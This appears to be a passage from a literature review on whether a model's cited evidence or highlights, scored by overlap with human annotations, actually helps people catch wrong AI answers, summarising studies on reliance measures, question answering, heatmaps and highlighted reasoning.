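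For quoted evidence, the narrower version seems more useful, because most readers won't have seen hundreds of graded examples that could teach them a model's habits. They have to judge whether this passage supports this answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that showing people either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation made their checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. That fits the idea that evidence reduces the effort of checking. But people shown the model's explanations were also worse at detecting the AI's errors.

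### Judging readers by outcomes or by strategy

Researchers usually call reliance on a model appropriate if people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if people accept an answer when they should expect the model to do better than them, and reject it when they should expect to do better themselves.

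The two standards can give different results. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure of the answer makes a sensible choice by accepting the model's, but if the model is wrong in that case, the outcome-graded standard counts the choice as overreliance. Or suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the model predicts that both will repay, but only one does. The outcome-graded standard implies that a bank employee should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time.

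The reader in the worked example could also be overrelying by one standard and not by the other. About 75% of the answers they doubt are right. If they would get only 70% of those questions right by working through the documents themselves, they would do best to accept the model's answers despite their doubts. They would then accept 76 wrong answers, each of which counts as overreliance under the outcome-graded standard. With the gold rationales, they would know which answers had low overlap. Only 67% of those are right, so they would do slightly better by answering those questions themselves.

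Someone who knows only the model's past record can do no better than always follow whichever is usually more accurate, the model or themselves, so the team can't outperform both. They can do better if they know that the model's "yes" is more reliable than its "no", or if they recognise situations in which it tends to fail, as experienced photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. Fok and Weld argue that adding an explanation will rarely improve on these strategies unless it helps the person verify the answer.

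Their criticism of outcomes is stronger for loans than for questions about a document, because whether a borrower repays depends partly on chance, while whether an abstract contradicts a claim doesn't. One wrong acceptance may be bad luck, but the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers over hundreds of questions show whether a rationale helps them tell the two apart. Outcomes are therefore a reasonable test of link 3, even if they're an unfair way to judge a reader's individual decisions.

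In practice, researchers still mostly judge reliance by outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of defining appropriate reliance, all of which depend on whether the answer was correct. The newer definitions also use the person's initial answer. Switching from a wrong initial answer to the model's right one counts as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping a right initial answer when the model is wrong counts as correct reliance on oneself. This separates people who were influenced by the model from those who already agreed with it, but it requires participants to attempt the task before seeing the model's answer, which a reader who uses quotations to save time would not normally do.

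Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy-graded idea into a formal measure. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate that would give an ideal decision-maker the best results. They then divide people's losses into two parts:

- Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely.
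- Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items.

A simplified version of this calculation applies to the reader who rejects all 308 answers they doubt and judges 644 answers correctly. Someone who also rejected 308 answers, but chose them perfectly, would reject all 200 wrong ones and judge 892 correctly. The first reader's 248 extra mistakes are discrimination loss. The remaining 108 mistakes are reliance loss, because anyone who rejects 308 answers when only 200 are wrong must reject at least 108 right ones.

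Guo, Wu and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the model too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that people did follow the model slightly too often, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the model's answers to accept, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

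The main version of this analysis probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, because its ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answers are correct. But a more conservative version supported the same conclusions. These participants needed help deciding which answers to doubt, so a rationale that only made them more trusting or more sceptical in general would have helped them little.

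## Studies that set overlap scores against human performance

Few researchers have measured both how closely a system's rationales overlap with human annotations and how well people judge the accompanying answers. In the most relevant experiment, Schuff, Adel and Vu asked people to judge answers from three question-answering systems. People wrongly accepted the most answers from one system and the fewest from another, although the two systems' evidence had almost the same F1. The experiment is small, and most other studies measure something a little different from verification, such as how helpful people find an explanation or whether it helps them answer a question themselves.

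### A correct answer with half its evidence

Schuff, Adel and Vu begin with a HotpotQA question about the area of the desert surrounding Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The gold rationale has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and the other giving the desert's area as 900,000 square kilometres. A system gives the right area but cites as evidence the sentence about Ghanzi's location and an irrelevant one about the town's size. Only one of its two cited sentences is in the two-sentence gold rationale, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

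The reader learns which desert it is but can't check its area. If the system had cited the sentence about the area instead of the one about the location, F1 would still be 0.50, but anyone who knew that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari could confirm the answer.

Evidence that scores zero for overlap with human annotations can still help people verify an answer, as when a system answers wrongly and cites exactly the sentences that led to the error.

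Schuff, Adel and Vu therefore propose two scores that don't require gold rationales. For the fact-removal score (FARM), they delete up to k sentences that the system rated as relevant, starting with the most relevant, and ask the question again. The share of answers that change is c_rel(k). They repeat this with sentences rated as irrelevant to get c_irr(k).

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

With k = 4, deleting relevant sentences changed 77.1% of one system's answers and deleting irrelevant ones changed 16.4%, so FARM is 0.771 / (1 + 0.164) = 0.66. FARM tests faithfulness, much like the deletion test in ERASER, but it counts changed answers instead of measuring the drop in probability.

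The answer-location score (LocA) depends on whether the answer appears in the cited evidence. I is the number of answers inside the cited sentences, O is the number outside them, and A is the total.

LocA = I / (A + O)

For the same system, 67.5% of answers were inside the evidence and 11.5% were outside it. The rest came from places that count as neither, such as article titles. LocA is therefore 0.675 / 1.115, or about 0.60.

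Readers can apply a version of the LocA check themselves by looking for the answer in the quotation, but wrong answers can pass this crude check. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly named Eleanor as the aunt of the Earl of Buckingham, and that answer would have passed because her name was in the facts the model had collected.

### Forty readers and three systems

The experiment compared three systems:

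- The baseline chooses its evidence and its answer separately, so the answer can come from a sentence it doesn't cite.
- "Select and forget" chooses its evidence first and then hides all other sentences from the part of the system that answers.
- The penalty system is the baseline with an extra cost during training that depends on both the answer and the evidence. The aim was to tie the two together, but the costs that worked best make gold evidence cheaper than other evidence whether the answer is right or wrong. The system learned to cite more of the gold sentences, along with more irrelevant ones.

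Each of the 40 participants judged 25 answers, either from one of these systems or from the gold annotations. They saw the question, the answer and the cited sentences, and said whether the answer was correct. Schuff, Adel and Vu discarded 12% of the responses because the participant already knew the answer, took less than 15 seconds, or took more than 5 minutes.

| | Baseline | Select and forget | Penalty system |
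|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Evidence precision | 78.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
| Evidence recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Joint F1 (answer and evidence) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| FARM(4) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Correct judgements, compared with baseline | | +9.2 points | +10.8 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, compared with baseline | | −9.25 points | −6.43 points |
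| Right answers rejected, compared with baseline | | +0.1 points | −4.4 points |

The last row is calculated from other figures in the paper. Participants overestimated the baseline's accuracy by 2.93 points and underestimated the accuracy of select and forget by 6.40 points. Each error equals the share of answers they wrongly accepted minus the share they wrongly rejected, so the change in wrong rejections can be calculated from these errors and the change in wrong acceptances.

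With both new systems, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They didn't reject more right ones, except for a trivial increase with select and forget, so they weren't just more suspicious of every answer.

Evidence F1 barely reflects these gains. It rose by less than a point for the select-and-forget system and fell by almost four points for the penalty system. A developer choosing by joint F1, which ranks systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard, would have picked the baseline, the system that gave readers the most trouble.

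One plausible reason for the improvement is that readers could find the answer in the evidence more often. The share of answers outside the cited sentences fell from 11.5% for the baseline to 6.9% for the penalty system and 1.5% for select and forget. Readers also wrongly accepted the most answers with the baseline, fewer with the penalty system, and the fewest with select and forget.

Participants who saw the gold answers and evidence made the most accurate judgements. But all of those answers were correct, so this condition can't show whether gold rationales help people catch errors.

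The paper also contains some evidence for link 2, the claim that poor overlap goes with wrong answers. When the baseline cited all of the gold sentences, 51.5% of its answers exactly matched the correct one, compared with 25.8% when it cited none. However, it cited none in only 2.1% of cases, and since about half of all its answers failed to match, those cases account for only about 3% of its failures. Even a reader who could recognise every one of them would miss nearly all of the baseline's mistakes.

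### The limits of ranking three systems

Schuff, Adel and Vu then ranked the three systems by 19 automatic scores and by ten measures of how people behaved, and looked for rankings that matched. Evidence recall ranked the systems in the same order as correct judgements did, and joint F1 ranked them in exactly the reverse order. FARM(4) and LocA did not match that order, but people accepted fewer wrong answers from systems that scored higher on either one.

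Three systems are too few to show that recall predicts accurate judgements or that LocA predicts caught errors. There are only six ways to rank three systems, so a score with no connection to human judgement would match the human ranking one time in six. Among 19 such scores, about three would match by chance.

Some of the rankings also depend on tiny differences. Recall matches the order of correct judgements only because select and forget scored 85.45 and the baseline 85.26. Even the strongest correlations are weak evidence because there are only three data points. Joint F1 and correct judgements have a correlation of −0.97, but chance alone would produce one at least that strong roughly 15% of the time.

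The human results are uncertain too. Everyone assigned to a system judged the same 25 answers, so each question accounts for about 4% of the judgements. The 9.25-point fall in wrongly accepted answers is therefore equivalent to everyone changing their mind about two or three questions. A system that happened to answer more of the 25 questions correctly would also give participants fewer wrong answers to accept. The overlap scores come from more than 7,000 questions, so they may not describe the evidence participants saw.

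If the human results hold up, the experiment shows that people can get better at judging a system's answers even when its evidence overlaps with human annotations no more than before, or less. It doesn't establish LocA or FARM as a reliable substitute for overlap scores.

### Ratings of fifteen systems

A follow-up study covers more systems but has a weaker measure of human performance. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, took ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and made five artificial ones by combining gold, random or excessive evidence with gold or random answers. Five crowd workers rated each system, for a total of 75 workers, and each worker saw 25 questions. Among other things, they rated how strongly they agreed that the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct.

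Most Kendall correlations, which compare rankings, between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1 correlated moderately with ratings of whether the explanation showed how the system reached its answer. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, placed joint F1 with the evidence-overlap scores. The ratings of explanations were in a different group, with LocA, joint precision and joint recall.

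The averages for individual systems are more informative than the correlations. The table shows some of these averages, with ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| System | Evidence F1 | Average words of evidence | "Helps me to decide if the answer is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, gold evidence | 1.00 | 58 | 6.2 |
| HGN (leaderboard) | 0.87 | 57 | 6.3 |
| AMGN (leaderboard) | 0.88 | 54 | 5.6 |
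| IRC (leaderboard) | 0.79 | 70 | 6.3 |
| Gold answers, every sentence | 0.12 | 924 | 5.6 |
| Random answers, gold evidence | 1.00 | 58 | 5.4 |
| Gold answers, random evidence | 0.00 | 56 | 2.4 |

Overlap separates real evidence from random sentences, which people found almost useless, but it is a poor guide to how people rated the evidence from working systems. IRC has the lowest overlap of the three leaderboard systems in the table, but people rated its evidence as highly as HGN's and no worse than the gold evidence. With only five raters per system, differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise.

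The system that showed every sentence has an evidence F1 of 0.12, because nearly everything it showed was irrelevant, yet people rated it as highly as AMGN. They may have been tolerant of having to read 924 words, or they may have found the relevant sentence quickly by searching for the answer. The system has a LocA of 0.998, so anyone using LocA to choose a system would need to limit how much evidence each system can show.

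Random answers paired with gold evidence are an extreme case of a model finding the right passage but giving the wrong answer. People still rated this evidence 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide, which supports the idea that good evidence can help people spot a wrong answer. But random text is often an absurd answer, while a model's real mistakes are more likely to be names or numbers of the kind the question asks for.

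Schuff and colleagues also argue that joint F1 has become less meaningful because developers aim for it, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target). They calculated the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings over a moving 12-month window of submission dates, and it fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. However, each window can contain only a few systems, because the ten real systems were spread over several years. The later systems may also have been too similar for any score to rank them reliably.

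A rating of helpfulness does not measure whether people judged the answer correctly. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. The low correlations in the follow-up study therefore show that overlap poorly predicts how people rate evidence, but they do not show whether it predicts how well people use it.

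### Heatmaps and image labels

Image classification offers a more direct test, because people can judge a label without reading anything. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public photographs with the label an image classifier had chosen and its confidence, and asked them whether each label was correct. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 everyday categories, and the rest judged breeds of dog. Some groups also saw heatmaps that coloured the parts of each image that had influenced the classifier, made with one of two well-known methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation.

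The counterpart of a gold rationale is a box that human annotators drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues used three scores to compare heatmaps with these boxes:

- In the pointing game, a heatmap scores 1 if its most intense point is inside the box and 0 otherwise.
- For intersection over union (IoU), a cut-off turns the heatmap into a highlighted region. The calculation is then the same as for text, with pixels instead of tokens.
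- For weakly supervised localisation, a program draws a box around the highlighted region. The heatmap scores 1 if the IoU of this box and the human one is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the human box around a bird covers 10,000 pixels and the heatmap highlights 2,000 of them, all on the bird's head. The heatmap counts as a hit in the pointing game, but its IoU is only 0.20. If the head is what distinguishes this species from similar ones, the heatmap may be more useful to a reader than one that fills the whole box.

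Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlation between each score and how often people judged the label correctly, using 150 photographs from each collection.

| Heatmaps and images | Correlation with correct judgements |
|---|---|
| GradCAM on ImageNet: IoU | 0.22 |
| GradCAM on ImageNet: pointing game | 0.21 |
| GradCAM on ImageNet: localisation | 0.15 |
| GradCAM on dogs, and Extremal Perturbation on both | −0.12 to 0.07 |

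A correlation of 0.22 means IoU accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. With 150 images, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.06 to 0.37. There may well be a real link in this one setting, but it is not strong. People often judged labels correctly even when the heatmap's IoU was below 0.2.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that very few people judged each image. The 161 ImageNet participants made 30 judgements each, spread over 450 images and five kinds of display, or about two judgements for each combination. Accuracy on an image with a given display was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise would make even a substantial link between overlap and accuracy look weak.

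The more serious problem is that all 150 photographs had correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues left out the misclassified ones because the human boxes mark the object named by the true label. When the label is correct, the only mistake a person can make is to reject it. The correlations can therefore show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people accept right answers, but not whether a badly placed one helps them catch wrong answers, which is the part of verification that people hope overlap predicts.

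Including the misclassified photographs would probably not have produced a stronger link between overlap and human performance. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one of their examples, the classifier labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap centred on the bird would overlap well with the human-annotated box and give the reader no reason to doubt the label.

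Their comparisons between groups suggest that the exact placement of a heatmap matters little. One group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a picture without any information about the classifier. On ImageNet, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 73.9% for Extremal Perturbation, and the differences are not statistically significant. (Two-thirds of the images in these figures had wrong labels, some because Nguyen and colleagues had altered them to fool the classifier.)

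Another group saw three photographs from the predicted category instead of a heatmap and had the highest accuracy, at 76.1%. The photographs help people catch errors like the bee-eater, which is obviously a different bird when seen next to three lorikeets with their blue and orange pattern. They have no overlap with a human box to measure, so overlap scores can't rank the most helpful display in the ImageNet experiment. The same display did not help with dogs, where accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 61.7% for confidence scores alone, probably because the example photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical.

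### Highlighted words

One encouraging pair of results on text highlights comes from *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023), which presents a method for highlighting the phrases that make a translation differ in meaning from the original. For instance, if an English text calls a song a "national anthem" and the French calls it a patriotic song, the method highlights both phrases. On English text, its highlights had an F1 of 62 against human ones. The standard methods LIME and SHAP each scored 41, slightly less than the 43 for highlighting words at random.

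Briakou and colleagues then found that the new highlights helped crowd workers spot small differences in meaning between translations. High overlap and better human performance occurred together, but the experiment only compared people with the highlights to people without any, so it doesn't show that highlights with higher overlap help more. Showing LIME's highlights to a third group would have tested that. Briakou and colleagues describe overlap as a rough guide for developing the method and warn that such measures can mislead.

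Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, compared highlights of different quality. They trained models to highlight words that resemble the ones people choose and that also influence the model's prediction. Five people then read 50 snippets from film reviews with highlights from several systems, and guessed whether the model had labelled each snippet positive or negative. In a separate task, they saw the model's label and rated how well the highlights fitted it. Every system highlighted the same number of words as the human annotators had.

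| Highlights | Correct guesses | Fit with the model's label (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | |
| UNIREX, with a trained highlighter | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| Human annotators | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, with highlights from a fixed formula | 72.0% | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.97 |

For most of these systems, higher overlap went with better human performance. The trained version of UNIREX had much higher overlap than the version that used a formula, and people did better with it on both tasks. SGT+P also had lower overlap than the trained version, and people did slightly worse with it.

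A2R+P is the exception. Its highlights overlapped well with the human ones, but people correctly guessed the label it predicted only 41.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Chan and colleagues explain that the model often predicted the wrong label, so people who inferred the true label from sensible highlights were wrong about the model's prediction. If people inferred the true label as often as they did with the human highlights, the model must have been right on only about a third of the snippets.

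Chan and colleagues treat this as an example of overlap scores being misleading, and the scores are misleading about whether people can predict a model's label. But the same highlights might be quite useful for verification. Suppose a model labels a review negative and highlights "warm" and "funny". Those words give a reader a strong reason to reject the label. The low rating for fit suggests that people did notice such mismatches. High overlap would then help people catch a wrong answer.

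People were also worse at the guessing task with human highlights (81.2%) than with no highlights (92.0%). In both conditions, the right guess was the snippet's true sentiment. Chan and colleagues attribute the imperfect result for human highlights to the difference between the true label and a model's prediction, but that can't be the reason if they scored the guesses against the true label. Perhaps people overthought how the highlighted words would affect a model's prediction. Human highlights didn't help with these short snippets, which people could easily understand without them.

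The study involved only five people, and their chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.25 for their guesses and 0.16 for their ratings of fit. The gap between A2R+P and the rest is too large to dismiss for those reasons, but the differences of two or three points at the top of the table are not worth interpreting.

### Free-text explanations and gold explanations

When a model explains its answer in its own words, the equivalent of overlap is the explanation's similarity to one a person wrote. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether this similarity predicts how much an explanation helps people. Participants answered a question, read an explanation from one of three language models, and answered again. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that require some reasoning, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice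 questions. Five people answered each question, and Joshi and colleagues took the majority answer.

| Result | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: wrong before the explanation, right after it | 18% | 15% |
| Not useful: wrong after it | 35% | 55% |
| Unsure: right both times | 47% | 30% |

The study measured similarity to the human explanations with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between BERTScore and these three categories was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. The association between the categories and whether the model had answered correctly was no higher, at 0.035 and 0.022. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three models on StrategyQA, also had the largest share of explanations that were not useful (44%).

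Some of their examples show that an explanation's quality may have little to do with its effect. One question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s and 1930s. The explanation wrongly puts the start of the movement in the late 1600s. People still changed their answer to the correct "yes", since the false date also implies that the works existed in Capone's lifetime. Another question is whether the gods Apollo and Baldur have similar interests. The explanation correctly associates Apollo with the sun and Baldur with light, but people still gave the wrong answer.

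The categories probably make the association look weaker than it is, because they depend heavily on what participants already know. An excellent explanation counts as "unsure" if participants could answer the question without it. "Not useful" includes both explanations that failed to correct a mistake and explanations that caused one, and a measure that separated the two might have been more closely related to similarity.

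Joshi and colleagues had more success with a score called GEN-U, which uses other language models in place of people. They took related questions, such as a rephrased version or one with the opposite answer, and had a model answer them with and without the explanation. Each related question scores:

- 1 if the model is wrong without the explanation and right with it,
- 0 if it is right both times,
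- −1 if it is wrong with the explanation.

The most common of these values is the explanation's GEN-U. On StrategyQA, its association with human usefulness was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for whether the original model had answered correctly. The 0.041 for BERTScore is a different statistic and isn't directly comparable. Joshi and colleagues still call the GEN-U association low. When they trained T5-Large to increase GEN-U, the share of useful explanations rose from 15% to 17%, the share that were not useful fell from 44% to 40%, and the model's accuracy fell by two points.

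GEN-U may do better than BERTScore because it measures how an explanation affects its reader rather than what the explanation looks like. In this respect it resembles the proposal to give a model's quoted passages to someone else and ask whether they support the answer. But calculating GEN-U requires correct answers to the related questions, so it can't be used as a warning when a model answers a new question.

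Participants in this study used the explanation to answer the question, not to judge an answer from the model. That is a reasonable stand-in for verification when people work out their own answer and compare it with the model's. Many readers won't do this, and the study can't show which of the model's answers they would accept.

In a further experiment by Joshi and colleagues, participants read the explanation for one question and then answered a related one. Human explanations helped them most. This is consistent with the near-zero association with BERTScore, because good human explanations can be useful even if similarity to them is a poor measure of whether another explanation is useful.

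### Evidence about individual answers

A proper test of whether overlap predicts usefulness for verification would record each rationale's overlap and whether readers accepted the accompanying answer, for both right and wrong answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) come fairly close in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave people claims to check, each with ten Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a search program. The paragraphs contained all of the gold evidence for 81.5% of the 200 claims. People judged claims less accurately when any of it was missing.

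This is evidence that recall matters for individual items, as one would expect when a necessary fact is missing. The effect may come partly from difficulty, since a claim with hard-to-find evidence may also be hard to judge for other reasons. The result also rests on few judgements. In the group that saw only the paragraphs, 16 people judged 20 claims each, so only about 60 of their 320 judgements would have concerned the 37 claims with incomplete evidence. The ten paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, also gave people much more to read than a typical quotation in support of an answer.

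No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to relate overlap to people's detection of errors item by item, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a large literature. Several recent papers report a measure of evidence quality and a separate study with people. *HANSEL* (2026) presents a system that shows users the evidence behind a web agent's answer. Two annotators checked 532 pieces of evidence and judged 84% of them to be visible on the page and relevant to the answer, before the developers tested the system with users. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) reports token F1 against human highlights, as well as people's judgments of whether the highlights help them identify the correct category. Such studies could link the two measurements if they recorded both for the same items and included enough wrong answers.

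*eTracer* (2026) tested whether people check citations better when they see contradicting evidence as well as supporting evidence. Thirty participants decided whether to include each sentence of a response, and all the evidence they saw came from gold annotations. This was a sensible way to keep the system's mistakes from affecting the comparison, but it made overlap perfect throughout, so the experiment can't show how lower overlap affects people's ability to check citations.

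*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) offers limited evidence of what readers look for when they have no gold rationale. Eight people rated how well passages supported a language model's answers. The system sometimes included an earlier mention of Amazon to make sense of a sentence beginning "we employed 29,239 people", but participants had already guessed the company. An overlap score that rewarded this extra context would have overstated how much it helped them. Another participant said that evidence with keywords matching the question and answer "feels more trustworthy".

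## Whether showing evidence helps people catch wrong answers

Quoted or highlighted evidence usually makes people more willing to accept a model's right answers, but its effect on wrong answers is less consistent. In some experiments, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they could see the evidence. In another, highlights raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from 28% to 45%. Even when researchers prepared the evidence by hand, people accepted about half of the wrong answers.

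This may not show up in overall accuracy, so the better measure is again the difference between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. Showing evidence has helped if this difference grows.

### Highlights in a passage people can read

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked 354 people to judge answers to 100 questions. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. Everyone saw the question, a passage from Wikipedia and the answer. Some people also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted. Others saw that highlight plus links between phrases in the question and phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing.

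One of the paper's examples shows why such links might help. The question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the passage names both the film's writer, Hayao Miyazaki, and the novel's author, Diana Wynne Jones. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones", its explanation would have to link "the film" in the question to "the novel" in the passage, and a reader who noticed the mismatch would see that the answer was wrong.

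| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and answer only | 90.4% | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Sentence highlighted | 92.4% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Sentence highlighted, phrases linked | 90.6% | 50.3% | 70.2% |

(The 55.4% follows from the other two figures in its row, since half of the answers were wrong.)

Lamm and colleagues told participants that the system was wrong about half the time, but participants still accepted about 71% of its answers. Even the wrong answers that participants caught most often were harder to judge than most of the right ones.

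These results are close to a best case because the researchers created the highlights and links themselves, working out by hand how a system that reasons this way would have reached each answer. When an answer was wrong, the links therefore showed where the reasoning failed. A real system might highlight something irrelevant or something that hides the mistake.

In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between raters and between questions, the links multiplied the odds of rejecting an answer by about 1.28, whether the answer was right or wrong. They may simply have made people more suspicious, although the averages suggest that the links helped people catch errors without making them reject more right answers. In the same model, highlighting the sentence alone multiplied the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by about 1.16 and slightly lowered the odds of rejecting a right one, but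 neither change is statistically significant.

Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, tested rationales that a model had chosen. The passages averaged about 490 tokens and the rationales about 60. Some raters also saw short notes in brackets that made the highlighted text easier to follow. For instance, one question was who revived Eshmun, a young man from Beirut. The answer appears in the key sentence only as "the grieving goddess", and a note identifies her as Astarte.

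Raters judged 470 answers, half of them wrong, with the whole passage in view. Without highlights, they took a median of 322 seconds for a set of five questions. Highlights saved about 21 seconds, and highlights with notes saved about 36. Both displays also made raters more accurate. The estimated effects imply that someone who was right 70% of the time without help would be right about 75% with highlights and 73% with highlights and notes. The difference between the two displays isn't significant.

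Eisenstein and colleagues report one effect for right and wrong answers combined, so the improvement could come mainly from people accepting right answers more readily. The system's wrong answers may also have been unusually hard to catch, because the study used only questions on which three versions of the system gave the same answer, and on this dataset such agreement was normally a sign that the answer was right.

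### When the quotation is all people have

People in those two experiments could ignore the highlights and read the passage, but someone who asks a voice assistant a question has no passage to read. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) studied this situation with more than 500 people in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. Each person accepted or rejected a system's answers to 40 questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. They gained 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one.

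People who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of answers correctly, not much better than guessing. Others also heard the system's confidence, either by itself or followed by a quotation from Wikipedia. Two groups saw the confidence and the quotation on a screen instead.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 76% | 40% | 68.1% |
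| Confidence and one sentence, spoken | 85% | 34% | 75.6% |
| Confidence and one sentence, on screen | 81% | 32% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a paragraph, on screen | 85% | 30% | 77.6% |

(The figures for right answers are estimates from the other two columns.)

Adding a spoken sentence helped people judge both right and wrong answers. The difference between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones grew from 36 to 51 points, a better result than with any display in *QED*.

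The design favoured the quotations, though. González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a quotation that didn't justify the answer. In normal use, such quotations could lead people to reject right answers. Also, no one saw the confidence alone on a screen, so only the spoken conditions isolate the effect of adding a quotation.

People still accepted about a third of the wrong answers. González and colleagues examined the cases that misled people and attributed 60 to 65% of the errors to quotations that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar but doesn't mention adoption. The system's stated confidence was only 37%.

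Another 30 to 35% of the errors came from words that the question and the quotation had in common. One question was how many teams play in baseball's National League. The system answered 30 and quoted a sentence that gives 30 as the total for two leagues, with 15 teams in each. An annotator might well have marked the same sentence as evidence for the right answer, so the quotation could have had a perfect overlap score. This is the kind of error that Elbakian and Carton expected human inspection to correct, but many people accepted the answer anyway. (Only one person sorted the errors into types, so the percentages are approximate.)

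People's impressions were a poor guide to which displays worked. In each group that heard either the confidence alone or some kind of explanation, at least 80% said the responses had helped them, as did half of those who got only the answer.

### Highlights that make wrong answers more convincing

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found in *HoT* that highlights made people worse at catching errors. In their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model repeats the question with the key facts highlighted in colour, then highlights the same facts where they appear in its reasoning. Someone checking the answer can then see which parts of the reasoning come from the question.

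Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

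People became faster and more trusting but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the difference between the two shrinking from 51 to 39 points. The experiment was small, and individual scores varied a lot. If the groups were about equal in size, the gain on right answers could easily be chance, but the loss on wrong answers is probably real.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy on real datasets, because models are right more often than they are wrong. Their figures imply that this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, highlights would raise the number of correct judgements from about 782 to 815, but also raise the number of wrong answers people accept from 28 to 45. Accepting every answer would produce 900 correct judgements. Highlights would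 therefore improve accuracy by leading people to accept more answers, most of which are right, even though people would catch fewer of the wrong ones.

One plausible explanation is that the highlighted facts are often correct even when the answer isn't. If a question mentions 12 boxes of 8 pens and the model adds the numbers instead of multiplying them, both highlighted numbers will still match the question. A hurried reader may see that the model copied the facts accurately and take this as a sign that the answer is right.

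Highlights can also draw attention away from the rest of a text. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had 480 people read comments by Wikipedia editors and predict what share of other people would call each one toxic. They chose from four ranges, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some participants saw a model's prediction, highlights on the words it classified as toxic, or both.

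| Display | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% |
| Highlights | 51.4% |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% |
| Model's prediction and highlights | 52.4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The model alone was right 37.5% of the time, because Carton, Mei and Resnick deliberately included many comments it misjudged.

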